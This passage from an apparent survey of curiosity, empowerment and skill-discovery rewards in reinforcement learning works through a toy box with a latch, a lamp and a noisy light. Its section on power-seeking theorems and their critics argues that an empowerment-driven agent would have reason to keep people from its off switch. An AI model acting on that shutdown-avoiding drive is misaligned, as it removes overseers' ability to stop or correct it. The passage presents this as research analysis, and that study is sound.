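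Learning progress did worse than wandering at random, which is surprising because pure noise offers no progress. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to measuring progress from a single observation, which is a poor guide to how much a model has improved. The formula also rewards noise, because the agent measures its improvement on the observation it has just trained on, and training on a random colour always makes that colour slightly less surprising. If each look at the box's light closes a hundredth of the gap between the model's prediction and the observed colour, the agent will receive about 0.014 bits of reward per look for ever.

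Their own remedy starts from the total improvement over everything the agent has seen. If error means surprise in bits, this total is compression progress, apart from the length of the model itself. Summed over a whole training run without discounting, most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(e_t^{\text{then}}-e_t^{\text{final}}\right).$$

Each step $t$ therefore contributes the model's error at the time minus the error the fully trained model would still make on that step. The agent can't know this final error yet, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. On the box, the critic would learn that 0.47 bits of surprise is normal for the light, and the reward for lifting the flap would fall to zero. The critic's task is easier than the world model's, since it only has to learn how hard each cell is to predict. Within 400 steps, its estimate for the random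 cells was within 5% of the true value. An agent that was given the true noise floor did only slightly better, with an error of 1.74. The demonstration is convincing, but it covers only one small grid.

Hou and colleagues also add a network that predicts errors, but theirs estimates how large an error the *previous* version of the model would have made. The reward is that estimate minus the current model's error. Each version's errors come from observations it hasn't yet trained on, which closes the leak. Assuming simple Gaussian noise, they proved that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero only when the gain is zero.

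In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, the agent reached 1,434 with a wall of flickering pixels and 1,340 when standing idle replaced its view with a random photograph. In both cases it reached more places than any other method tested, and it came a close second in the maze without noise.

Another remedy is to train a network to guess which action led from one state to the next, and then measure the agent's prediction errors only in the features that this network uses. The colour of the box's light doesn't help the network guess which button the agent pressed, so the features leave it out. This fails if the agent holds the remote control, because static on the screen is then strong evidence of what it just did. Hou's team gave a simulated car an extra control that froze the car and produced random readings. An agent that used these features covered 91% of the possible states without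 the extra control, but only 13% with it. Coverage fell from 91% to 61% for disagreement, and from 77% to 67% for learning progress. Learning progress held up best, but it was far from the best method without the noise.

Ensembles tolerate noise because their members eventually predict the same probabilities for random outcomes. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested this with noisy televisions in three grid-world puzzles. Agents without an ensemble almost never solved the puzzles, while those with one kept solving them throughout training.

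Their paper also corrects a different fault in disagreement, which is double counting. An agent that plans fifteen steps ahead can earn the full reward for pressing the same mysterious button fifteen times, although the first press might settle the matter. Information gain doesn't have this fault, since the gain from a whole plan is the sum of what each step adds to the ones before it. Joseph and colleagues approximate this with

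$$r_t=\log\left(\text{disagreement}_t+\text{noise}-\text{overlap}_t\right),$$

where the overlap is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the plan would already explain. If the models disagree about a button with a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.1, the bracket is 1.1 for the first planned press and 0.19 for the second. In one puzzle without a television, this led to about ten times as many successes as plain disagreement. In another, a novelty reward led to about twice as many successes as their method, but theirs was the only one that ranked among the best on all twelve of the tasks they tried.

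Rewarding information gain can fail if the reward measures information about the wrong thing. In Belikov's example of a fair die, an agent that treats the top face as a hidden state gains $\log_2 6\approx2.6$ bits about that state from every throw, even though it learns nothing about dice. Similarly, lifting the flap always gives 0.47 bits of information about the current colour. The gain runs out only if the agent instead counts what it learns about the light's rule.

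### The agent still learns the light's rule

These remedies change how long the agent watches the light, but they don't remove the light from its model. An agent that seeks information gain stops watching the light only once it has learned how the light behaves. After a thousand looks, it has estimated the light's rate to within about 0.01, and its model uses the current colour to predict the next one. The agent gets the same reward for a bit of information about the light's rate as for a bit about the latch, so its model ends up with all eight states if it has room for them.

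This is because the drive affects only which experience the agent collects, while a *training loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, determines what the model keeps from it. Keller and colleagues enforced this separation in their experiment, and Bhaskara and Wang likewise trained the same network in the same way for every reward they compared. A model trained to predict everything visible on the box will keep the light, and one trained to predict only the lamp will drop it, whichever drive was used to collect the record.

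Haber and colleagues treat the choice of what to predict as a separate problem. Their world model could predict the next images, which is hard because images contain so much detail. It could work out which action the agent took, which is easier but sometimes impossible. For example, if the agent pushes an object straight into the floor, nothing moves, however hard it pushes. The model could also predict a compressed encoding of the next image. Because the agent seeks out its own model's errors, the loss that the designer chooses also shapes the agent's curiosity.

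A drive can still ruin a model by giving it too little data about what can be learned. On the learnable half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the agent that sought prediction error ended with an error of 7.11, slightly worse than the 7.07 that a model would have scored by predicting "half black, half white" for every pixel. The network could learn those cells, as the other agents showed, but this agent had spent nearly all its time among the random ones.

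### Paying for prediction and charging for memory

One way to learn an abstraction without a reward is to penalize detail in the objective itself. *Information theoretic approach to interactive learning* (Still, 2007) does this with *mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing one thing provides about another. *Information Theory and Learning* (Nemenman, 2000) had earlier measured the complexity of a series by the mutual information between its past and its future, called *predictive information*. A constant series has none because there is nothing to predict, and pure static has none because its past doesn't help predict its future.

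Still adds actions and a cost for memory. The agent has a history $h$, which it summarises in an internal state $s$. It takes an action $a$ and then observes $z$. It chooses both its summary and its policy to maximise

$$I[\{s,a\};z]-\lambda\,I[s;h]-\mu\,I[a;h].$$

The left-hand term measures how well the summary and the action together predict what comes next. The penalty is $\lambda$ for each bit of history that the agent keeps in the summary, and $\mu$ for each bit that its policy depends on. As $\lambda$ rises, the summary becomes more abstract, until every history leads to the same internal state.

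This gives definite answers on the box, if the agent presses buttons at random so that all eight states are equally common. Each bit it keeps about the latch and the lamp gives it a full bit about the next observation, because the buttons always work the same way. A bit about the light gives it only 0.53. The agent can also keep a blurred memory of the colour, which is slightly better value, but never gives more than 0.64 bits per bit stored. So the best summary is:

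| Price of a bit, $\lambda$ | What the agent keeps |
| --- | --- |
| Above 1 | Nothing |
| Between 0.64 and 1 | The latch and the lamp |
| Below 0.64 | The latch, the lamp and a blurred memory of the colour |
| Close to 0 | Everything |

At a penalty of 0.5, for example, the agent's memory of the colour is right about 95% of the time. The middle range, between 0.64 and 1, is a success because the agent learns the latch-and-lamp model with no reward, no prior over rewards and no hint about which features matter. Any penalty in that range works, so the designer doesn't have to find one exact value. If each action is a sequence of five presses and the agent predicts only what it will see afterwards, the range widens to between 0.11 and 1, because the light's current colour is little help in predicting its colour five steps later.

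The objective also guides behaviour, quite differently from a search for errors. Still's analysis shows that the best policy balances a preference for actions with unusual results against a preference for actions whose results the agent's summary predicts well. An agent with this objective has no reason to prefer static to a working button. If it never touches the box, it can have at most 0.53 bits of predictive information, all from the light. Pressing buttons at random creates more to predict and raises this to 2.53 bits, the most the box allows.

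Still's derivation assumes that the agent already knows the probabilities of what follows each history and action, so the theory explains how to condense knowledge more than how to get it. Also, $\lambda$ is a free parameter. In Still's example, a team of robots have to send each other their internal states over a limited channel, and the channel's limit determines $\lambda$. Without a limit of that kind, somebody has to choose its value.

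A more basic limit is that the agent drops the light because it is noisy, not because it is useless. If the light alternated strictly between red and green, one bit about its colour would predict a full bit of the future, just as with the latch. Any value of $\lambda$ that let the agent keep track of the latch would then also make it keep track of the light, even though the light is useless. If the light were instead a warning that flashed at random, the agent would drop it for any $\lambda$ above zero, however useful the warning was.

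### Paying for regular arrangements

Sancaktar and colleagues reward an agent for structure in the world instead of in its memory. They noticed that robots rewarded for disagreement between their models' predictions tend to create disorder. Throwing or flipping a block makes the predictions diverge, while a stable stack soon becomes predictable. These robots therefore learn little about building, whereas children start to build aligned and symmetrical arrangements within their first few years.

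The researchers describe a scene by a list of symbols and reward the robot for repetition in the list. If $p(x)$ is the share of the list that symbol $x$ takes up, the reward is the negative entropy

$$r_{\text{regularity}}=\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

For example, the symbols might be the distances between pairs of blocks. Four blocks in a row at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 have six distances between them, but only three different values, so the entropy is 1.46 bits. At positions 0, 1, 4 and 6, all six distances differ and the entropy is 2.58 bits, so the robot gets more reward for the evenly spaced row.

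A reward for regularity alone would give the robot no reason to try anything new once it had found a tidy arrangement. The full reward is therefore $r_{\text{regularity}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{disagreement}}$, where the designer sets $\lambda$. With this reward, a simulated robot arm that played freely with six blocks began to build towers, and its world model was then substantially better for assembly tasks it had never practised. This is good evidence that the reward helps a robot collect useful experience, but assembly tasks also favour regularity, so the designers had chosen a reward that suited the test.

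The list of symbols determines which arrangements count as regular. If the list contains each block's coordinates, the robot prefers rows parallel to the edges of the table. If it contains distances, a diagonal row is just as good, but the robot tends to push the blocks into a clump. The designer also chooses how coarsely to round the numbers.

For the box, this choice affects which states the agent aims for. Suppose the list has one symbol for each feature, with 1 for an open latch, a lit lamp and a green light, and 0 for their opposites. The most regular states are then the ones where all three symbols match. Nothing about the box favours either convention, but if the designer had used 1 for red instead, the agent would aim for a red light with an open latch and a lit lamp.

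This reward also doesn't change what the model represents. The robot's world model still predicts the position, orientation and velocity of every block, however tidy the table is. Only the list of symbols, which the researchers wrote, ignores detail. It typically includes the blocks' positions but not their velocities.

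## Can an agent model only what it can control?

A curious agent keeps the box's indicator light in its model because it can learn the rule the light follows. An agent could instead keep only the details that its actions affect, or that affect what its actions do. Neither button changes the light, and the light doesn't change what the buttons do, so this agent could leave the light out without knowing anything about later tasks.

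### Empowerment on the box

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a measure of control in 2005. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, write the empowerment of a state $s$ over $H$ steps as

$$\mathcal{E}_H(s)=\max_{p(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1})} I(A_0,\dots,A_{H-1};\,S_H\mid S_0=s).$$

The agent chooses how often to use each sequence of actions to maximise the mutual information between the sequence and the final state. This maximum is a *channel capacity*, a quantity from communication theory. If the agent used the box to send messages to an observer who knows the starting state and sees only the final one, empowerment would be the most information it could send per message.

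If the latch is open, pressing A changes the lamp, pressing B shuts the latch, and waiting does neither. The observer can tell these three outcomes apart, so the one-step empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. If the latch is shut, pressing A has the same result as waiting, which leaves two outcomes and 1 bit. The indicator adds nothing to either figure, because its next colour has the same probabilities whatever the agent does. Unreliable control lowers empowerment. If A worked only half the time, empowerment with the latch open would fall to 1.17 bits.

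| Steps | Latch open | Latch shut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 3 or more | 2 bits | 2 bits |

An agent whose reward was its one-step empowerment would open the latch and leave it open. With a three-step horizon it would have no preference, because it could reach any combination of latch and lamp from any starting state.

Still's objective excluded the light only because it was noisy, but empowerment would exclude even a perfectly predictable light, because the agent couldn't affect it.

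### Learning skills that an observer can tell apart

The number of action sequences grows quickly. The box has about 3.5 billion sequences of twenty steps, and none of them can react to what happens along the way. Most current methods therefore replace sequences with *skills*, which are policies $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ that each have a code $z$. *Mutual-information skill discovery* trains them as follows:

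1. The agent draws a code at random and follows that skill from a state $s_0$ to a later state $s^+$.
2. A second network, the *discriminator*, sees both states and estimates the probability $q(z\mid s_0,s^+)$ of each code.
3. The agent earns $\log\frac{q(z\mid s_0,s^+)}{p(z)}$, where $p(z)$ is how often it draws that code. This is large if the discriminator is confident and right.
4. Both networks train on the result, so the skills come to lead to places that the discriminator can tell apart.

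The average of this reward never exceeds the true mutual information between the code and the later state, and equals it if the discriminator's probabilities are exactly right. If the latch is open and the agent has three equally common skills (pressing A, pressing B and waiting), a perfect discriminator gives an average reward of 1.58 bits. A discriminator that always assigns the right skill a probability of 0.9 gives 1.43 bits.

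Ji and colleagues call the information that a set of skills conveys from a given state *effective* empowerment, and the most that any set could convey from that state *potential* empowerment. In their example, a hiker who climbs to the peak of a mountain can choose from many trails, which raises potential empowerment, and walking down one of them uses it. Skill discovery teaches the agent to use different trails but not to climb to the peak.

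### What the discriminator needs to know

To guess the skill, the discriminator needs only the details of the two states that help identify it. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, use this to learn an abstraction without a reward. They write the discriminator as $q(z\mid\phi(s_0),\psi(s^+))$, with a separate encoding for each state. The *forward* encoding $\phi$ groups states by what the agent can do next, and the *backward* encoding $\psi$ groups them by how the agent reaches them. They assume both encodings are *minimal*, meaning two states share a code exactly when swapping them would never change the discriminator's best guess.

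The two groupings can differ. Suppose a corridor leads to a door that is randomly locked half the time. The agent reaches the door in the same ways whether or not it is locked, so the locked and unlocked states share a backward encoding. But the agent can do more when the door is unlocked, so their forward encodings differ. Earlier methods used one kind of encoding for both purposes. In a small example, two states had the same future but different pasts. Forcing their backward encodings to match, as well as their forward encodings, reduced the starting state's empowerment from 1 bit to zero.

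The forward encoding also does not depend on which button produces which effect. If one version of a game uses A to jump and B to crouch, and another swaps them, the best skills are still "jump" and "crouch". Bastankhah and colleagues proved that two states share a forward encoding if every action in one has a counterpart in the other with the same outcomes.

Their main theorem divides the state into three parts:

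$$P(s'\mid s,a)=P(y'\mid y,w,a)\,P(w'\mid w)\,P(e'\mid e).$$

The agent can influence $y$ but not $w$ or $e$. $w$ affects what the agent's actions do to $y$, while $e$ has no effect on $y$. On the box, $y$ is the latch and the lamp, $e$ is the indicator, and there is no $w$. If the buttons worked only in daylight, daylight would be $w$.

By the theorem, at least one of the best possible sets of skills ignores $e$. The future value of $e$ contains no information about the skill, so it can't help the discriminator directly. A skill might still react to $e$, for example by pressing A on green and B on red. The proof replaces such a skill with one that simulates a light and reacts to that instead. The real light never affected the latch or the lamp, so the simulated one works just as well.

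The agent can therefore ignore the light, but empowerment alone doesn't make it do so. With the latch open, one skill could be "press A on green and B on red", another "press B on green and A on red", and a third "wait". A discriminator that knows the starting colour can decode these perfectly, so they also convey 1.58 bits, but the discriminator now has to encode the colour. To exclude such skills, the researchers assume that among equally good policies the agent uses the one whose actions depend least on the state. Given this assumption, minimal encodings, and a noise process that can move from any value to any other, both encodings drop $e$. As in Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem, the simplicity comes from a separate requirement, while empowerment ensures that the agent gives up no control by being simple.

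The encodings can also discard too much. Suppose the agent reaches states H and K in the same ways, and from each it can choose to go to J or L with certainty. A third action leads to J with probability 0.2 from H and 0.5 from K, and otherwise to L. The action distribution that maximizes empowerment gives the third action zero probability, because that action only mixes the outcomes of the other two, so both encodings merge H and K. The agent can then no longer predict how likely the third action is to lead to J. It doesn't need to if the reward depends only on the state, because going directly to the better of J and L is at least as good.

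This can't happen if $y$ and $w$ change deterministically and, for any two of their values, the agent can reach both from some common starting point in $n$ steps. The backward encoding for $n$-step empowerment then keeps every distinction in $y$ and $w$, which is enough to act optimally for any reward that doesn't depend on $e$. On the box, two steps are enough, and the agent learns the model of the latch and lamp without a reward prior or a memory penalty that has to be set.

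### Tests with added noise

Bastankhah and colleagues tested this in a maze, with a simulated four-legged robot, and in a simulated kitchen that the agent saw as images. They added random numbers or random pixels that drifted over time and affected nothing else. After skill discovery, changing a real feature moved the encoding about a thousand times as much as changing a noise feature, measured by variance. In the maze, a linear formula recovered the agent's position almost perfectly from the encoding. The researchers then gave the agents rewards, and those that used the frozen encodings did much better in all three environments than those that used the raw, noisy observations.

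The researchers put no explicit pressure on the networks to be simple, yet even much larger networks still ignored the noise. This is good evidence that the minimality assumptions are reasonable in practice. The evidence that the encodings are useful is weaker, because the comparison was with no filtering.

A side experiment used noise that, like the indicator, was predictable from one step to the next. A representation trained on bisimulation distances kept this noise, even though the reward didn't depend on it. The method includes a transition model, which had learned to predict the noise.

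### Working out the action from a later state

A related method, AC-State, predicts actions instead of skills. As Bastankhah and colleagues describe it, an encoder $f$ and a predictor train together to estimate the first action that the agent took on the way from one observation to another $k$ steps later:

$$P(a_t\mid f(x_t),f(x_{t+k}),k).$$

The box shows why $k$ has to be more than 1. Suppose the agent presses buttons at random. To identify the last action, the encoder needs only three codes: open and lit, open and dark, and shut. The lamp can't change while the latch is shut, so encoding whether it is lit then only helps when $k$ is larger. For example, with $k=2$, if the box was shut and dark and is now open and lit, the agent must have pressed B and then A. If it was shut and lit before ending up open and lit, the agent may have pressed B at either step. The encoder therefore needs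 a separate code for each of the four combinations of latch and lamp, but it can still ignore the colour.

The method's encoding is guaranteed to be independent of the noise if the agent's actions during data collection were. If the controllable part is also deterministic, and the agent can get from any state of that part to any other within a limited number of steps, the encoding is guaranteed to recover that part completely.

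The agent's actions need to be independent of the noise, or the encoder may keep the noise. With the latch shut, pressing A and waiting have the same effect. If the agent habitually pressed A on green and waited on red, the colour would be the only clue to what it did, and the encoder would keep the colour. Bastankhah's team tested this in a maze by mixing movement towards a goal with movement that followed the noise. The encoding contained little of the noise when the behaviour was 95% independent of it, more at 60%, and more still at 20%. An agent that doesn't yet know which features are noise can't easily ensure that it acts independently of them. Skill discovery avoids this difficulty because it also trains the behaviour that produces the data.

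### Control over what?

Until recently, researchers had maximised potential empowerment only in small or simple worlds. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond such worlds by using two policies. The first is trained to reach states from which many distinguishable skills are available, and the second carries out a skill from wherever the first stops. The first policy's reward is an estimate of the empowerment of the state where it stops, based on how well a discriminator identifies the skills carried out from there.

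The agent played a version of Crafter, a survival game, for a billion steps without any external reward. It reached seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per attempt, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic method. It gathered materials, made tools, built shelters and fought off zombies.

The researchers had to choose which variables empowerment would cover. In Crafter they included only the agent's inventory. If they had also included health and hunger, the agent would have gained empowerment from being able to lower its own health. In another test, a four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 variables, including the robot's joints, the robot walked to the centre of the arena. When it covered only the ball's position, the robot went to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions. Given many continuous variables, some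 versions of the method learned tiny movements that the discriminator could tell apart but that achieved nothing.

The designer's choice of what to count can also determine the abstraction. Suppose the designer of the box counts only the latch and whether the lamp and indicator agree. With the latch open, one-step empowerment is 1.29 bits, because the indicator sometimes interferes when the agent tries to control whether they agree. The agent now needs to track whether they agree and can forget whether the lamp is on. Empowerment alone removes the indicator only if the designer counts the whole state, or the latch and the lamp.

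### Details that matter but that no action can change

The matching task rewards the agent when the lamp matches the indicator. With a model of only the latch and the lamp, the agent knows how to set the lamp but not which setting to choose. The guarantee for the backward encoding doesn't cover this reward, because the reward depends on $e$. Ollivier's broad reward priors gave some weight to whether the lamp matches the indicator, but empowerment gives it none.

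One reply is that uncontrollable details usually matter because they affect something the agent can control. A traveller can't change the weather, but snow that closes a road affects where the traveller can go, so snow belongs to $w$ and stays in the model. Rain that closes no roads also belongs to $w$ if the state includes the traveller's clothes, because rain and an umbrella jointly determine whether the clothes get wet.

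This reply covers many cases, but not the matching task, where only the reward connects the light and the lamp. People often set tasks like this. For example, "press the button when the light turns green" connects two things that have no physical effect on each other.

The reply also depends on what the agent can see. Suppose the indicator light warns of overheating, and heat disables the buttons. If the agent can see the temperature, it can safely drop the light from its model. If the temperature is hidden, the light may be the only evidence of whether the buttons will work. Bastankhah's theorems assume that the agent sees the whole state, so they don't establish what it should keep when the temperature is hidden.

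A better reply is that the agent can add the light later. Since the light and the buttons don't affect each other, their rules are separate. An agent that learns of the matching reward can add one number, the 0.1 chance of a colour change, without relearning anything about the latch or the lamp. It can estimate that number from any record that includes the colours, regardless of how it was pressing the buttons. The agent can therefore model what it controls first and leave out the rest provisionally. But it must either have kept the raw record or be able to look again. If it stored only its encodings and must now act without further practice, it can't recover the colours.

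### Empowerment and readiness for many rewards

Empowerment and reward-robustness are partly connected. Ji and colleagues consider an agent that has learned a set of skills, then receives a random reward function and picks the best skill for it. The rewards are independent and Gaussian, with variance $1/b(s)$ in state $s$, where $b$ is a reference distribution over states. They proved that the agent's expected reward, averaged over the reward functions, is at least

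$$\frac{I(Z;S^+\mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx0.8,$$

with the information in natural units (1 bit is 0.69). Unlike an earlier guarantee about the regret of discovered skills, this one covers an agent that can only choose among the skills it has.

For a single step on the box, with all eight states weighted equally in $b$, the bound is 0.54 with the latch open and 0.34 with it shut. The true averages are about 2.2 and 1.4. The bound is loose, but the open latch is better on both measures.

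The two measures don't always agree. Suppose one panel has two buttons, each of which always lights its own lamp. Another has three buttons, each of which lights its own lamp 85% of the time and otherwise lights one of the other two at random. Empowerment is 1 bit for the smaller panel and 0.83 bits for the larger. But if each lamp has an independent random reward, pressing the best button earns an average of 0.56 standard deviations on the smaller panel and 0.66 on the larger. The third button adds more reward than the unreliability takes away, so empowerment ranks the panels in the wrong order.

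The gap can be much larger on devices with continuous states. If an agent can set a dial to any of a thousand positions within a millimetre, it has about 10 bits of empowerment, but a reward that varies smoothly will be almost the same at every position. Ji and colleagues proved that empowerment can grow without limit in such cases while the benefit for later rewards shrinks towards zero. They proved a similar result for uneven reward priors, where an agent can have high empowerment but be badly prepared because the things it controls rarely affect rewards.

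### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure control by average reward instead of information. For a distribution $\mathcal D$ of reward functions, they define

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right],$$

where $V^*_R$ is the value of acting optimally for reward $R$. They subtract $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts. They prefer this to empowerment partly because empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon. In one of their examples, empowerment keeps switching between two values as the horizon goes from odd to even. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) treats the two measures as different ways of putting a number on the same thing, the ability to make outcomes different.

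Suppose the box also has an off switch that the agent can never undo. If we ignore the indicator, the agent can stay in any of five states: off, or one of the four combinations of latch and lamp. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent values the distant future almost as much as the present. While the box is on, the agent's POWER is about 5/6, the expected value of the highest of the five rewards. Once the box is off, the agent's POWER is 1/2. Switching off is optimal for only one reward function in five.

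The theorems apply to any reward function, even if the rewards aren't independent, and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after a second action. Then, if certain other conditions hold, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. The proof swaps the rewards between the smaller set of options and its copy, which turns every shuffle that favours the second action into one that favours the first. For agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, a weaker condition is enough, and it often holds when shutdown is a single inescapable state. On the box, for example, a reward of one point for being off has five shuffles, and four of them favour staying on.

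This is a result about *instrumental convergence*, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes as the idea that certain goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents optimising for the long term will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also set out the limits of their proofs. The theorems concern optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can see completely, and designers don't choose rewards at random. Seeking POWER isn't always optimal either: in one example, the action that leads to more POWER is best for only a third of reward functions. (A theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the approach to policies that are only nearly optimal.)

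Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Power would help an agent achieve its goals, but the agent may also have goals that rule out taking it, just as most people would benefit from more money but few rob banks to get it.

He also argues that the counting proves too much. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the box's off state became twenty such states, five out of six random reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. Either agents really would go there, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all the dreaming states as much the same, in which case counting states tells us little about what agents do. The second possibility is more plausible, and it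 makes the theorems depend on an abstraction, because the number of options an action leaves open depends on which states count as different in the model.

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. To predict its behaviour, we would need to know which rewards training is likely to produce. This is a convincing objection to using the theorems as forecasts. They show that avoiding shutdown doesn't require an unusual goal, but not how often trained systems will have goals that lead them to avoid it.

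These objections don't remove the concern about an agent driven by empowerment itself, which would favour staying on even without shuffled rewards. When the box is off, every action has the same result, so the agent's empowerment is zero and it loses reward for as long as the box stays off. The agent in *Scaling Empowered Agents* learned to gather resources and survive for this reason, which is a sign of success in a game. In the real world, the same drive would give an agent a reason to keep people away from its off switch, unless the designer added something to outweigh it.

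Some researchers therefore want AI systems to protect people's options instead of their own. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which agents behaved helpfully when they maximised a person's empowerment and adversarially when they minimised it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops measures of human power for this purpose, based on people's ability to achieve many different goals.

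## Why should an agent be curious at all?

Curiosity and empowerment give an agent something to do with an unfamiliar device, but their formulas don't explain why an agent should want information or control. Animals have such drives. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys will work on mechanical puzzles for hours for no reward, and *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) collects similar findings. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore a new place than eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to get there.

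Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in the drive to explore. An older theory held that animals learn to like exploring because it has led them to food, but children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that link. A learned liking also fades when the food stops, while exploring stays rewarding without it.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turn this into an optimisation problem. They take a learner $A$, a distribution $P$ of environments it may be born into, and a fitness function $F$ that scores its whole life. Evolution, or a designer, chooses the reward function $r$ that the learner will try to accumulate. The *optimal reward* is

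$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim A(r,e)}\left[F(h)\right],$$

where $h$ is the history that results when the learner lives in environment $e$ with reward $r$. Fitness itself is one of the candidate rewards, so the best reward can't do worse than it. The interesting cases are those in which another reward does better.

In one experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst, although drinking itself didn't raise fitness. When the penalty was too large, agents spent so long drinking that they ate too little.

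Another experiment produced behaviour closer to curiosity. Two boxes held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions favoured opening boxes, so the agent spent the first half of its life running between the empty boxes and opening them. When food appeared, it immediately ate at nearly its full rate, while an agent with a fitness-based reward still had to learn how to get food from the boxes.

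The argument relies on the learner being limited. An ideal planner that knew $P$ and maximised fitness directly would achieve the highest possible expected fitness, so no substitute reward could improve on it. The agents in these experiments learned by simple trial and error, which did not prepare them for food that hadn't appeared yet, and a liking for boxes made up for this.

The liking was also fixed. The reward depended only on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, so opening a box was as rewarding the thousandth time as the first. That is more like a taste for handling things than curiosity, which wears off. The 2010 version of the theory lets reward depend on the agent's history, and *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) restates the problem as learning such a reward, which can depend on everything the agent has experienced in its lifetime.

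Singh and colleagues also conclude that there is no mathematical difference between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, which seems right. Eating contributes to fitness much more directly than opening an empty box does, but evolution selects both behaviors because they tend to increase fitness.

### When should novelty attract?

Psychologists disagree about what makes people curious. Some theories say people seek whatever is newest to them, while others say they seek things they already half understand. Dubey and Griffiths (2020), in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, argue that either kind of theory can be right, depending on how the past relates to the future.

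Their agent faces a list of items, such as questions it may have to answer. Item $k$ will come up with probability $p_k$, and the agent would respond correctly with probability $c_k$, its confidence. Confidence grows with the number of past encounters $n_k$ at a learning rate $g_k$, so that $c_k=1-e^{-g_kn_k}$. The value of everything the agent knows is its chance of getting the next item right, $V=\sum_k p_kc_k$. Curiosity about an item should then match how quickly one more encounter would raise this value:

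$$\frac{dV}{dn_k}=g_k\,p_k\,e^{-g_kn_k}.$$

If past encounters don't predict what will come up, $p_k$ doesn't depend on $n_k$, and for items that are equally likely and equally easy to learn, curiosity is highest for the newest. If familiar items are more likely to return, $p_k$ grows with $n_k$, and curiosity is proportional to $n_ke^{-g_kn_k}$. This peaks when the agent's confidence is about 63%, because new items are unlikely to come up again and the agent already knows the most familiar ones. In the researchers' example, someone in San Francisco has little reason to wonder about the weather in Kakamega until a new job takes them there.

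They tested this with 40 trivia questions. People rated their confidence and curiosity, then went through the questions again and could reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds. Afterwards they could earn money by answering ten of the questions. One group knew that the ten would tend to be ones they had felt confident about, and they mostly revealed answers they were moderately sure of. The other group knew that the ten would be random, and they revealed more answers the less confident they were.

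In another experiment, 209 people had to find the key presses that unlocked coloured boxes. The easy boxes took a sequence of one key, the medium boxes three and the hard boxes six. With little prior exposure, people spent most of their guesses on the medium boxes. They switched to the hard ones after more time with all three kinds, or if they knew that the hard ones had an 80% chance of coming up for a bonus.

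The experiments show convincingly that people change what they look up depending on what they expect to need. The experiments are weaker evidence about curiosity without a task, because participants could earn money from the answers. The first ratings, which people gave before they knew how the bonus questions would be chosen, peaked at moderate confidence, as the theory predicts for a world where familiar things recur. But confidence explained only a small part of the variation in those ratings.

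Suppose an agent expects to need the rule for each of the box's two buttons 45% of the time and the rule for its indicator light 10% of the time, and learns all three rules equally fast. It ignores the light until it is 78% confident about both buttons, then starts to study the light as well. Low usefulness delays the agent's curiosity about the light, but only a downside to looking could remove it.

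### What a probe is worth

Suppose a device has two buttons, one of which works, and the agent has no idea which. It will use the device $N$ times and earn one point each time it presses the working button. Before the first use, it can give up $c$ points to run a probe that reveals which button works. It earns half a point per use on average without the probe, and a full point with it. The probe therefore gives an average net gain of $N/2-c$ points, so the agent should run it if $c$ is less than $N/2$.

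This assumes the agent doesn't see whether each press worked. If it does, its first press reveals everything the probe would have, and the probe saves it only half a point in total.

| Later uses | Worth of the probe before its cost, results hidden | Same, results visible | Information from the probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
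| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 bit |

So the number of bits is a poor guide to the value of information. Its value also depends on how often the agent will use it and whether the agent would have learned it anyway.

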